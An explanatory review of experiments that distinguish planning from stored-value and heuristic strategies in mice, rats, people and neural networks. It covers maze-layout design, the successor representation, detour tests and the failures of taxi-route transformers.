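These simulations of idealised agents show what each mechanism can do, but not which one a particular animal or network uses. They also show that choices alone can't always identify a planner. With 10,000 replays, SR-Dyna makes the same choices as a planner, although it does the work in advance and only looks up the results in a table when it has to move. Russek and colleagues suggest using timing to tell the two apart, because a search takes effort at the moment of choice, while SR-Dyna needs a rest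 period beforehand. SR-Dyna is less of a concern for a neural network with fixed weights tested immediately after an edit, since the network cannot retrain a table held in its weights.

### The edit that exposes the recomputed table

In the two-corridor layout, the agent that recomputes its table passes. Removing the last link blocks the old policy's move from L5. The only remaining move is back to L4, so it gets all the probability. At L4 the old policy still goes forward, so the predicted path alternates between the two rooms and never reaches G. Going left is therefore worth 0, or very little if the old policy sometimes moves at random. Going right is worth 0.531, so the agent goes right.

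The recomputed table leads to the right choice but gives the wrong value for a step to the left, which is really worth 0.430. The planner gets 0.430 by calculating that it would turn round at L1 and come back. The table is based on the agent continuing from L1 as it always has.

This assumption is harmless as long as the agent has to change its choice only at the room where it is standing. To expose it, the experimenter needs an edit whose correct response includes a different choice further along. Take the original layout, with the left-hand corridor intact, and suppose that it always had a side passage from R3 to a dead-end room D, which shares a wall with the goal. The edit opens that wall. The new route is

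S – R1 – R2 – R3 – D – G

It takes five moves and is worth 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 0.656, which beats the six moves and 0.590 on the left. A planner goes right.

The recomputed table includes the new opening, but the old policy always went straight on from R3 and almost never entered D. The predicted path on the right therefore still takes seven moves and is worth 0.531, so the agent goes left. To do better, it would have to work out that it should choose differently at R3 and D as well as at S.

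Used together, the two edits separate more policies than either does alone:

| Policy | Remove L5–G | Open D–G |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | right | right |
| Successor representation recomputed under the old policy | right | left |
| Search of 5 moves, then old estimates | left | right |
| Goal-direction rule, stored route, reaction to adjacent walls, old successor representation | left | left |

The five-move search has its own row because the second edit has a depth of five, meaning that the search reaches G through D on its fifth move. A cruder rule of avoiding whichever side has changed would also pass the first edit, but it would go left on the second and fail. A rule of heading for whatever has changed would fail the first edit and pass the second. An agent that goes right whenever anything looks different would pass both, and the easiest way to detect it is to repeat the tests in a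 mirror image of the layout. In larger mazes, where there are many more possible rivals, an experimenter can have a computer search for layouts where their choices differ.

### Agents that have a model and still adapt slowly

It might seem that an agent with an accurate model of its world would be safe from these mistakes. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, tested that with agents that were still learning. LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". Their first world was a 25-by-4 grid with a goal at each end, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. After an agent had learned to head for the first goal, they cut its reward to 1 and let the agent experience the change only from nearby, behind a one-way passage. They then tested it from the middle of the grid, where the best choice had changed from one end to the other. (This is a change of reward, so it resembles latent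 learning more than the removal of a link.)

The researchers scored each agent by its regret, which is the share of test runs that missed the better goal, multiplied by the number of training steps between tests and summed over all tests. An agent that adapts without further training scores 0. An agent that learned a model of single moves and planned thoroughly with it scored 0, even when they slowed its learning tenfold or cluttered its observations with irrelevant information. Another agent had the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current location before each move, and it scored 1,720. Q-learning, a standard method without a model, scored 39,520. To adapt immediately, an agent with a good model also had to carry the change through to the place where it chose its goal.

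Van Seijen and colleagues then varied the model itself. A one-step model predicts where a given move leads. A five-step model predicts where the agent will be five steps after a given move. For the four moves in between, it assumes that the agent will behave as usual, as a successor representation does. The one-step model scored 1,680, the two-step model 24,870 and the five-step model 34,770. Without the preliminary training, the order reversed and the five-step model learned fastest, so ordinary learning speed would have been a misleading guide to how each agent would respond to a change.

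Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model, searches with it and relies on a learned value where the search stops. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to build up speed to climb a hill, with a second goal added at the bottom. Lower scores are better, and a full planner would score 0. MuZero's best score was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a method that has no model. MuZero therefore did much better than Sarsa(λ) but fell well short of a full planner, even though this problem is far simpler than the Atari games it had mastered. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that the parts of MuZero that depend on its past policy are responsible, but they say more experiments would be needed to establish the cause. The routes took 80 to 120 steps, so old values at the end of a shorter search could have had the same effect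 as they do in the two-corridor layout. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) later reported similar difficulties with local changes and suggested that they were a trend among the deep model-based methods of the time.

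## How can obstacle layouts be chosen so that the hypotheses disagree?

The two-corridor layout has only one real choice point, so two hand-picked edits went a long way. A larger maze has hundreds of combinations of position and goal, and at many of them a planner and a goal-direction rule take the same move. An experimenter can treat the choice of layout as a search problem:

1. Generate many layouts at random, and repair or discard any in which some places cannot be reached.
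2. For every position and every goal, compute the move that each hypothesis predicts.
3. Count the *diagnostic decisions*, which are the choice points where the predictions differ.
4. Keep the layouts with many diagnostic decisions.

The search requires only the hypotheses, not the agent, so a computer can check thousands of layouts before the first experiment. To find an edit, the experimenter runs the same search over pairs of layouts that differ by one wall and keeps the pairs in which the planner's first move changes to one that no rival hypothesis predicts.

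### A maze with 60 removable walkways

*Disambiguating planning from heuristics in rodent spatial navigation* (Pereira, Machens and colleagues, 2019) used this method to design mazes for mice. The maze is a 6-by-6 grid of raised platforms joined by up to 60 removable walkways. That allows 2<sup>60</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, although many leave some platforms cut off. On each trial, a light comes on at one platform, the mouse walks there for a reward, and then another randomly chosen platform lights up. Because the goal keeps changing, a fixed route is of little use.

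The rival hypothesis was vector navigation, a form of the goal-direction rule based on straight-line distance. The researchers generated thousands of random layouts and calculated the fraction of decisions in each on which planning and vector navigation would produce different moves.

The full study, which Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) published as *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, gives the exact calculation. For a mouse at platform l with its goal at g, let P<sub>S</sub> be the set of moves that shorten the remaining path the most, and P<sub>V</sub> the set of moves that shorten the straight-line distance the most. The pair (l, g) counts as informative if the two sets have no move in common and l has at least three neighbours. Then

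F = (number of informative pairs) / (36 × 35)

Using sets handles ties, where one move might satisfy both hypotheses. The three-neighbour condition excludes corridors, where a mouse that doesn't turn back has only one way to go.

Pereira and colleagues also wanted a flat distribution of *betweenness centrality*, which is the fraction of all shortest paths that pass through a platform without starting or ending there. If five platforms stand in a row, there are ten pairs and so ten shortest paths. Four of these pass through the middle platform, three through each of its neighbours and none through the two ends. If the five platforms form a ring, one shortest path passes through each, so the distribution is flat.

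If centrality is unevenly distributed, a mouse can beat chance without taking the goal into account. A platform on many shortest paths is a better choice on average than a dead end, wherever the goal is, so the mouse could learn to prefer walkways that lead to such platforms. This preference helps less in a flatter maze. The researchers measured flatness as the mean centrality divided by its variance, and looked for layouts on the *Pareto front*, where no other layout they had generated was better on one criterion without being worse on the other.

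In the 2019 experiment, seven mice trained for nine days on one layout. Planning explained their choices better than vector navigation did, and each session yielded hundreds of informative decisions. The 2019 paper is a two-page summary, so the 2026 study is better evidence.

### What the mice did

For the full study, Pereira and colleagues generated 170,000 connected layouts, 10,000 for each of 17 walkway counts. They started from the complete grid, removed walkways at random until the required number remained, and swapped walkways if any platform was cut off.

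The layouts with the most informative pairs tended to be one long corridor folded to fit the grid. These separate the two strategies well, but the mouse has little to decide except which way to go along the corridor. The 2026 study gives this as its reason for wanting flat centrality, and doesn't repeat the 2019 argument about habits. Centrality is very high in the middle of a long corridor and low at its ends, so the second criterion favours mazes with many smaller obstacles.

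A pilot group of eight mice used a maze the researchers had designed by hand. The maze was a poor test because planning and vector navigation recommended the same move for most combinations of position and goal. Another eight mice then went through four mazes in order: the complete grid, the hand-designed maze, Maze A (the best at separating the strategies) and Maze B (a compromise between the two criteria). The researchers collected 59,651 routes with 282,855 choice points.

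The researchers scored choices at forks where the strategies disagreed, counting only the first visit to each platform on each trial so that a mouse correcting a mistake would not be counted as planning. On the first day in the hand-designed maze, the mice chose the shortest path slightly more often than chance. Their choices were well above chance on the first day in Maze A, and in Maze B they performed at a high level from the first day.

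To measure how much each strategy contributed, Pereira and colleagues fitted a model that gives each available move a a score:

A(a) = β<sub>V</sub>V(a) + β<sub>S</sub>S(a) + β<sub>B</sub>B(a)

V(a) is the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, S(a) is the reduction in path length, and B(a) is 0 for a U-turn and 1 for any other move. The probability of each move is e<sup>A(a)</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>A</sup> over all available moves. In the fitted model, the weights for distance and path length could also change with experience of the maze.

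The weight for path length was much larger than the weight for straight-line distance, but both were reliably above zero (p < 0.001 and p = 0.010). The influence of path length grew with experience, and there was no clear evidence that the influence of straight-line distance changed. The mice therefore seem to have relied mainly on the structure of the maze and less on the direction of the goal. The study may underestimate their reliance on direction, since a mouse that could not see exactly where a distant light was would also have made errors in vector navigation.

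This is strong evidence against vector navigation as the main explanation, but much weaker evidence for planning. S(a) comes from the true map of the maze, so a large β<sub>S</sub> shows that the mice tended to choose moves that shortened their path, but not how they found those moves. A stored successor representation could produce many of the same choices, as it did when the goal moved in the two-corridor layout. Pereira and colleagues consider it unlikely that the mice learned a separate habit for every goal, because the mice learned quickly and learning that many habits would be slow. They describe the results as consistent with planning, but say further work is needed to determine the mechanism, which could also involve stored long-range relationships between places.

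The first-day results have a similar limitation, because a session lasted about 45 minutes, long enough for a mouse to learn a good deal about the new maze. A stricter test would change one walkway and score the mouse's first relevant decision after it discovers the change. The researchers suggest adding or removing one link per session as an extension of the task.

### How many decisions are needed?

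Real agents are inconsistent, so one diagnostic decision rarely settles the matter. Suppose that a planner makes the planner's move with probability p, and that the rival makes it with probability q. Every time the agent makes this move, the odds in favour of the planner go up by a factor of p/q. Every time it makes the other move, they change by a factor of (1 − p)/(1 − q). If the agent really is a planner, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

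D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

per diagnostic decision. Decisions on which the hypotheses agree add nothing.

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, D is 0.2 × ln 1.5 = 0.081. Evidence of 100 to 1 corresponds to ln 100 = 4.605, so the experimenter needs about 57 diagnostic decisions (4.605 / 0.081). If only one decision in five is diagnostic, the agent has to make about 284 decisions in all.

| Planner and rival make the planner's move with probability | D | Diagnostic decisions needed | Total if one in five is diagnostic |
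|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.081 | 57 | 284 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.339 | 14 | 68 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.832 | 6 | 28 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.758 | 3 | 14 |

A better layout can reduce the total by making more of the decisions diagnostic, but the planner's consistency matters even more. A diagnostic decision from a 0.9 planner provides about 22 times as much evidence as one from a 0.6 planner. It may therefore help to choose forks where the right move has a large advantage, since a noisy agent is more likely to get them right.

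The table gives the number of decisions at which the *expected* evidence reaches 100 to 1. A planner with p = 0.6 has only about an even chance of reaching that level in 57 decisions, and the experimenter would need about 130 for a 90% chance. In the last row, there is a 73% chance that all three moves are the planner's, which gives 9<sup>3</sup> = 729 to 1, but a single slip leaves only 9 to 1. With five decisions, the evidence still reaches 100 to 1 after one slip, so the probability of reaching it rises to 92%.

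The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent. A mouse that is wrong about one walkway may make the same mistake every time it passes, and a network that always takes its most likely move will repeat its choice if it is given the same maze again. Fifty-seven decisions from 57 different layouts therefore provide more evidence than 57 from one layout. Conclusions about mice in general depend on the number of animals, because extra decisions from one mouse are evidence only about that mouse.

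### Using the hypotheses to generate the test

Researchers who study vision have the same difficulty with image classifiers. Two accurate classifiers agree on most ordinary images, even if they work in very different ways. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, construct images on which they disagree. For models A and B, and two possible labels such as 7 and 3, the basic version of their score for an image x is

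c(x) = min{p<sub>A</sub>(7 | x), p<sub>B</sub>(3 | x)}

where p<sub>A</sub>(7 | x) is the probability that model A gives to the label 7. The score is high only if both models are confident and they disagree. The researchers start from random noise and adjust the image repeatedly to raise the score, and they accept it if the score reaches about 0.75. Then they show it to people. A person who sees a 7 provides evidence against model B, and a person who sees neither digit provides evidence against both models.

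In their first experiment, 30 people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. A model that had learned how images of each digit are distributed predicted people's judgments best overall. On the ordinary digits alone, models trained only to tell the digits apart did better, so an experimenter who used only those would have preferred the wrong models. None of the nine models predicted people's judgments as well as people predicted one another's, so even the best model was not a full account of human vision.

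The same score works for mazes, with "right" and "left" in place of 7 and 3. If a planner goes right with probability 0.9 and the rival goes left with probability 0.6, the layout scores 0.6. Walls are either present or absent, so the search can't adjust them gradually like the pixels of an image. It can instead add or remove one wall at a time and keep the changes that raise the score.

If a planner and a rival always disagree at two-way forks, their scores must add up to 100%, and an agent that fits neither may give both about 50%. The same constraint applies to the results in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,008 controversial images, each designed to make two of four image classifiers disagree. Sixty people had to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices between 48.6% and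 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted it, which is close to chance. But the two targeted models always chose opposite labels, so exactly one of them matched each answer, and the average across the four models had to be about 50%. The informative result is that no model did clearly better than the others. A further 17 models that weren't used to make the images matched people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

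### Choosing environments to identify the goal

So far the agent's goal has been known, but the choice of layout can also help to find an unknown goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who watches an agent to infer its reward function, meaning how much each square of a grid is worth to it. In a single maze, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. An agent that always walks to square x may value only x, or it may also value a square y that it passes on the way. New walls can separate the two possibilities. In one of the paper's example mazes, there are squares from which x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and from those squares the agent goes to y.

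Their method keeps the set of all reward functions that fit everything observed so far. For each candidate maze, it works out how much of this set the agent's behaviour would rule out in the worst case, and picks the maze where that amount is largest. They tested an approximate version on simulated agents in 10-by-10 grids, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the estimated value of any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The lowest error from a single maze was more than 5.

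*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also selects environments adaptively. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) chose from sets of 100 random mazes. With 20 demonstrations, one version of their method learned a reward function as useful across the mazes as the one learned from 100 demonstrations when they took the mazes in turn.

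These methods cannot show that an agent plans, because they assume that it does. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always behaves optimally, and Villin and colleagues assume that it is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If the agent instead follows a goal-direction rule and gets stuck in a dead end, an experimenter using these methods may infer that it values the dead end. When both the goal and the mechanism are in doubt, the experimenter should list combinations of the two, such as "plans a route to the cheese" and "heads straight for the top-right corner", and look for layouts that distinguish all of them.

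Villin and colleagues also found that their method often selected mazes in which every goal was blocked. Their simulated agent moved at random in these mazes, which revealed that all the squares it could reach had the same value. Such mazes could help test for planning too, since an agent following a goal-direction rule would still head for a blocked goal. But a real agent that had never encountered an unsolvable maze might behave unpredictably.

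### Keeping a new layout within the agent's competence

A search for disagreement tends to find extreme layouts, like the folded corridors in the mouse study, and an agent may fail in them for reasons unrelated to planning. Golan and colleagues had a similar problem, because many of their images looked like noise to people. Reznik and colleagues dealt with it by searching only images that a generator trained on photographs could produce. These images often looked odd, but people classified them consistently.

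For a maze-solving network, the equivalent is to draw candidates from the program that generated its training mazes, remove any it has already seen, and keep the size, number of walls and path length within the training range. The experimenter should not also match how often the correct route starts by leading away from the goal. If such routes were rare in training, the network may have learned the goal-direction rule because the rule worked well enough, and the test needs to detect this.

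Each diagnostic layout should also have a control of the same size and path length in which the planner and its rival make the same moves. An agent that also fails the control may simply find mazes of that size too hard. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a benchmark for language models, has 1,050 mazes in seven sizes and three levels of difficulty, which could help to find the right size. Like the cheese mazes, these have no loops, so every choice at a junction is clearly right or wrong. They don't suit a forced detour, though, because without loops, blocking the path leaves no other route.

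Layouts can be chosen by difficulty. In *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020), researchers generated 2,000 random mazes, chose some that their model predicted would need different amounts of planning at the start, and timed how long people took to make their first move. An experimenter could similarly choose layouts with a range of edit depths and see where an agent begins to fail.

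Animals need some preparation before they can attempt a complex maze, and that preparation can affect the result. Pereira and colleagues first trained their second group of mice for 17 days on a small maze with six platforms, which taught them that a light meant water without showing them the larger mazes. The mice then spent ten days on the complete grid, where vector navigation always works. On their first day in the hand-designed maze, they relied on vector navigation more than the pilot mice had, and the researchers suggest that the time on the complete grid may explain this. All the mice met the mazes in the same order, so their good start in Maze B may also be partly due to practice at learning new mazes.

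## What do forced detours and reversed route choices show?

The mice in the previous section worked in mazes that stayed the same throughout a session. A forced detour removes the usual route from a maze the animal already knows. *"Insight" in Rats*, published by Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik in 1930, reported a famous version. Three paths led from the start to food. The shortest ran straight ahead, the second shortest joined it shortly before the food, and the longest reached the food separately. The rats came to prefer the paths in order of length, shortest first.

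Tolman and Honzik then blocked the shortest path in one of two places. A block before the junction left the middle path open. A block after the junction, on the shared stretch, closed both shorter paths and left only the longest. Either way, the rat ran up the shortest path, met the block and returned to the fork. When the block was on the shared stretch, most rats then took the longest path without trying the middle one.

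The correct response depends on where the path is blocked. A rat that falls back on its next favourite path takes the middle one both times. To choose correctly, the rat has to work out that the middle path leads to the stretch it has just found closed.

Psychologists soon disputed the word "insight", and by 1937 they were discussing disturbance at the block and forced movement as alternatives. The successor representation suggests a more precise objection. Suppose that the shortest path reaches the junction in two moves and the middle path reaches it in four, that the food is two moves beyond the junction, and that the longest path takes eight moves. The rat has a stored table of future visits, which it doesn't update. It merely attaches a penalty of 1 to the place where it got stuck. With the same discount of 0.9 as before, the choices at the fork are worth:

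| Block | Middle path | Longest path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the junction | 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.590 | 0.9<sup>7</sup> = 0.478 | middle |
| Just after the junction | 0.9<sup>5</sup> − 0.9<sup>3</sup> = −0.139 | 0.9<sup>7</sup> = 0.478 | longest |

The shortest path has a negative value in both cases. This rat chooses correctly both times without working out that any route is closed. It avoids the middle path because that path usually leads to a place that now seems bad.

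An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the junction a second exit, three moves from the food. On the next run, a planner would take the shortest path to the junction and leave by the new exit, reaching the food in five moves. A rat that avoids the place where it got stuck would take the longest path.

A later Tolman experiment, the sunburst maze, has a worse replication record. Rats that could no longer use their usual path had to choose from a fan of new ones, and many reportedly chose a path that pointed towards the food. elduvelle (2026), a researcher who helped write a meta-analysis of this experiment, says in a social media post that the most solid replication attempts found completely different results. This isn't direct evidence against the 1930 maze result, because that maze uses familiar paths. But even if the sunburst result replicated perfectly, it would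 be weak evidence of planning, because a rat following the goal-direction rule would also choose the path that points towards the food.

### Seeing a block, meeting a block and being pushed

Researchers use the word "detour" for tests that require quite different inferences.

| Design | What the agent has to work out | Simpler policy that may also pass |
|---|---|---|
| It can see the block before it leaves | that a distant change makes its usual first move worse | a successor representation recomputed under the old policy |
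| It meets the block on the way | which other routes the same block closes | avoiding the place where it got stuck |
| The experimenter pushes it off its route | where it is now, and which move is good from there | a goal-direction rule, or a stored best move for every place |

In the two-corridor layout, the agent can see the block before it leaves, so its first move is the one to score. If the agent only discovers the block on the way, the informative choice is at the first later fork where the block affects which route is best, since walking up to an unknown block is not a mistake. The agent also has to remember the block until it reaches that fork.

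Russek and colleagues point out that planners and agents with stored values should differ categorically here, not just in how fast they learn. The difference shows on the first attempt from a distant starting point, before the agents with stored values can relearn. Averaging over ten attempts removes much of this difference.

A push moves the agent without changing the layout. A stored route then fails, because its next move no longer fits the agent's position. But an agent that has learned the best move from every room needs no lookahead after a push, and neither does one that follows a compass on open ground. A push therefore mainly tests whether the agent knows where it is and responds sensibly in places it would not normally visit.

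### Rats and people in the Tartarus maze

In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) built the Tartarus maze to compare rats, people and several policies on the same detours. The maze is a square of 10 by 10 removable sections with a hidden goal in a fixed place. Nine rats walked through the real maze for chocolate milk. Eighteen people moved through a virtual copy at a rat's speed, looking for a hidden gold star that earned them money.

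Both groups first learned to find the goal on the complete square. The researchers then removed sections, leaving gaps in the direct route to the goal. Each rat and each person faced 25 layouts, with ten trials on each. Every trial on a layout began from a different starting point and allowed 45 seconds to reach the goal. The maze mixes two of the designs above, because the animals could see some gaps from a distance and discovered others on the way. Fog limited the view in the human version, so the rats could see more of their maze than the people could.

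De Cothi and colleagues compared the results with those of three simulated agents. One stored a long-run value for each move. Another learned a model of which squares connected and searched it for a route. The third stored a successor representation and updated it from experience.

In one analysis, the researchers led each agent along the paths that the rats and people had taken, and calculated the probability it assigned to each next move. The successor-representation agent best explained 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The agent that stored values for moves fitted worst.

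The researchers also let the agents choose their own paths, with settings fitted to each individual, and measured how closely these paths matched the real ones. The successor-representation agent again came closest overall for both species. However, people's paths were closer to the planner's in the first five trials on a new layout (p = 0.004) and closer to the successor-representation agent's in the last five.

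People may plan at first and then switch to a stored table as they gain experience, but the later trials also had longer and more complicated routes, so the change may reflect difficulty instead. The two analyses also gave different results for the early trials, since the one based on individual moves supported the successor representation throughout.

Another reason for the planner's poor fit is that it made too few mistakes. It reached the goal more often than either species during the first five trials on a layout. A planner that searched only a few moves ahead, or remembered the gaps imperfectly, would make more mistakes and might fit better, but the comparison did not include one. The result is good evidence against the particular planner that de Cothi and colleagues simulated, but weaker evidence against planning in general.

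A successor representation did well on detours in the Tartarus maze, although the stored version failed the detour test that Russek and colleagues simulated. Russek and colleagues scored the choice before the agent had made a new trip, while the agents in the Tartarus maze walked around each layout for ten trials and updated their tables as they went. The good fit is therefore better evidence of how rats and people adapted over several attempts than of what they could infer from a single encounter with a gap. Both species reached the goal on the first trial of many layouts, sometimes by a nearly optimal path, but in an open maze an animal can also get round a gap by following its edge.

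The simulated agents seemed to have the most trouble with layouts where the best moves contradicted those of the previous layout. But these layouts changed many squares at once, so the results don't show which facts the agents failed to update.

### Reversing the better route

A route inversion makes the worse of two routes the better one. The experimenter can produce the same inversion by changing either the rewards or the connections, and comparing how the agent responds to each change shows what it stores.

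Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used this comparison with people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. Participants first saw two sequences of three pictures, each sequence followed by a reward. If the pictures are numbered so that 1 → 3 → 5 leads to a reward of 10 and 2 → 4 → 6 leads to a reward of 1, participants should prefer to start at 1.

Next, the participants saw only the later parts of the sequences, beginning with picture 3 or 4. In the reward condition, the rewards had changed places, so picture 5 now led to a reward of 1 and picture 6 to a reward of 10. In the transition condition, the rewards stayed with their pictures but the links had changed, so picture 3 now led to picture 6 and picture 4 to picture 5. Finally, the participants chose between the starting pictures, 1 and 2, which they had not seen since the change.

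Starting at 2 is now correct in both conditions, and by the same margin. A planner should do equally well in both, because it puts together the link it learned at the beginning and the facts it learned later. For a stored successor representation, the conditions are very different. The row for 1 lists visits to 3 and 5, and the row for 2 lists visits to 4 and 6:

| | Value of 1 | Value of 2 | Choice |
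|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| After the rewards change | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| After the links change | 10 | 1 | 1 |

These values ignore discounting, which would shrink both equally. In the transition condition, the participant has learned that 3 now leads to 6, but this updates only the row for 3, so the row for 1 still predicts a visit to 5.

According to the summary in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024), people did well above chance but far from perfectly in both conditions, and slightly better when the rewards changed. A mixture of planning and fixed habit cannot easily produce this small difference. If someone plans on a share w of choices and otherwise repeats the old preference, their success rate is w in both conditions. If they also use a stored successor representation on a further share u, their success rate rises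 to w + u when the rewards change but stays at w when the links change. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with a successor representation.

Other mechanisms could produce the same difference. A planner might learn new links more slowly than new rewards. Giallanza and colleagues propose instead that people recall individual episodes. Their model stores each picture with its context and outcome. When a picture appears, the model compares it and the current context with every stored episode, then averages the episodes, giving more weight to the closest matches. In simulations, this reproduced the human results without a table of future visits. Uneven performance after the two changes therefore suggests that people don't rely only on ordinary planning and habit, but it doesn't identify what else they use.

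### When the rejected branch becomes the best one

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the task online with 520 people (*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*). The results most useful here come from 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. The environment had ten states, with four paths leading from the start. After 24 learning trials, participants had nine trials that began partway along a path, where they could discover a change. They then made five choices from the original start without seeing the outcome.

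Besides changing rewards and links, the researchers put a large new reward on a branch that had been worth avoiding, much like the novel policy revaluation that Russek and colleagues simulated. This test should distinguish between the two main explanations of the earlier result. A planner that is slow to learn new links should pass because no link has changed, while a successor representation learned from the participant's own choices should fail, as it did in those simulations.

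The participants adapted to the new reward on the avoided branch about as well as to other reward changes. They largely failed to adapt when the links changed, switching paths no more often than in a control condition where switching was wrong (p = 0.855). These results contradict the standard successor representation. They also show that people can fail to reverse their choice after the links change, even when they have learned the original task well.

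A successor representation could still explain the results if its table predicted the visits a person would make by moving at random, rather than by following their usual choices. Musial and colleagues suggest that people could form such a table during the first four learning trials, which sent them down each path once.

An invented example shows why this helps. Option A leads to a fork with rewards of 15 and 0, and option B leads to a fork with rewards of 30 and 0. The experimenter then raises the 0 after A to 45.

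| | Value of A after the change | Value of B after the change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 45 | 30 | A |
| Table based on usual choices | 15 | 30 | B |
| Table based on random moves | (15 + 45) / 2 = 30 | (30 + 0) / 2 = 15 | A |

The random-move table gives the wrong values for both options but still leads to the right choice. An experimenter who uses an avoided branch to test for planning therefore has to include the table's predictions as well as the planner's. Setting the new reward to 25 would make a good second test, because a planner would correctly choose B, while the random-move table would lead to A, valuing A at 20 and B at 15.

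The evidence that people use such a table is modest. Musial and colleagues compared models using a score that balances fit against complexity, where lower is better. A reduced form of the random-move table scored 141.3 and the planner that learns links slowly scored 148.3, each with a standard error of almost 6. Participants responded fastest after the links changed, at about 529 milliseconds compared with 576 after a change in reward, which is hard to explain if they were searching through the new links. But the researchers devised the random-move explanation after seeing the results, and they say the data can't clearly distinguish it from the slow-learning planner.

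The setting also mattered, as both low-risk and high-risk drinkers seemed to rely more on stored values for moves when they collected drinks in a virtual bar. A person's failure on an inversion is therefore evidence of what they did in that setting, but not necessarily of what they can do.

### The taxi that collapses after one wrong turn

The Manhattan taxi networks provide the clearest example of a disagreement over what a failed detour means. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones. They sometimes picked the replacement at random, and sometimes picked the legal move that the network ranked lowest. They always left a route to the destination that fitted within the 100-move limit. With the lowest-ranked moves, the share of valid rides was:

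| Training rides | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest paths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, but about a third of its rides failed when one move in a hundred was changed. Its training rides averaged about 41 symbols, or about 38 moves without the origin, destination and end marker. If each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, the probability that a 38-move ride has no replacements is 0.99<sup>38</sup> = 0.68. That is almost exactly the share of rides that succeeded, so a single replaced move seems to have been enough to make most rides fail.

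This calculation is rough because rides vary in length, but it shows how little efficient routes reveal about an agent's response to a forced detour. The training data for a network trained only on shortest paths contains no rides that have gone off course, so its training never required it to learn how to continue one.

Vafa and colleagues attributed the detour failures to an incoherent map. As further evidence, the map they had reconstructed from the random-walk network's rides contained streets with impossible directions. To check whether a few scattered mistakes could explain this, they randomly corrupted correct rides at the network's error rate and drew a map from them. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

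That control rules out mistakes scattered at random over the rides, but not a correct internal map used from the wrong position. If the model tracks the taxi's position incorrectly, it will choose moves that are legal at the wrong intersection, and the map reconstruction will assign those moves to the taxi's true position. The errors would then be systematic even though every street on the internal map was right.

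### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in the random-walk network. They repeated the harshest version of the test on 10,000 pairs of places, forcing the least likely legal move with probability 0.75 whenever the destination would remain within reach. The taxi stopped at its destination on 63.6% of rides, made an illegal move on 25.6% and stopped somewhere else on 10.7%. (The success rate is higher than the 51% that Vafa and colleagues reported with a standard error of 5 points, so it is safest to compare scores only within the same set of tests.)

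The network represents 4,516 intersections as directions in its activations, and 90% of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The overlap does little harm when the activations point strongly along the direction for the true intersection. When this signal is weak, stray activity can make another intersection's direction the strongest. That is often harmless too, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, and the network can use its record of recent positions to recover. But if the two intersections allow different moves, the taxi may try to take a street that doesn't exist.

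A single forced move did not weaken the position signal any more than a move the network chose itself, but forcing many moves in a row did. By move 60, out of a maximum of 100, the taxi was typically about 30 moves from its destination. In 32.3% of the states in detour rides, the taxi had made at least 40 moves and still had at least 20 to go, compared with 0.4% of the states in rides like those in training. In long rides, the signal was weaker the further away the destination was. It was also weaker on routes to which the network assigned low probability, and the forced routes had very low probability.

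An experiment on 800 partial rides supports the role of distance. Beckmann and colleagues kept the origin and moves the same and changed only the destination, from a nearby place to a distant one. The position signal weakened in 86.5% of cases, although the taxi's position was the same. Changing the destination also makes the earlier moves less probable, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of distance.

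Beckmann and colleagues also caused the failure deliberately. In 400 cases where the network was working normally, they pushed its activations towards the direction for a wrong intersection. At the highest strength, its preferred move became illegal in 48% of cases, and all of those moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. Pushing towards the true intersection caused no illegal moves. These results are strong evidence that a network with a good map can produce illegal moves by misjudging its position.

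### What repairing the position signal achieved

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should prevent some of them. Beckmann and colleagues first tested this at the moment of failure, either by restoring the signal for the true intersection or by removing the stray activity for other intersections. Both repairs lowered the probability of illegal moves in every category of failure, while random edits of the same size removed at most 9% of that probability.

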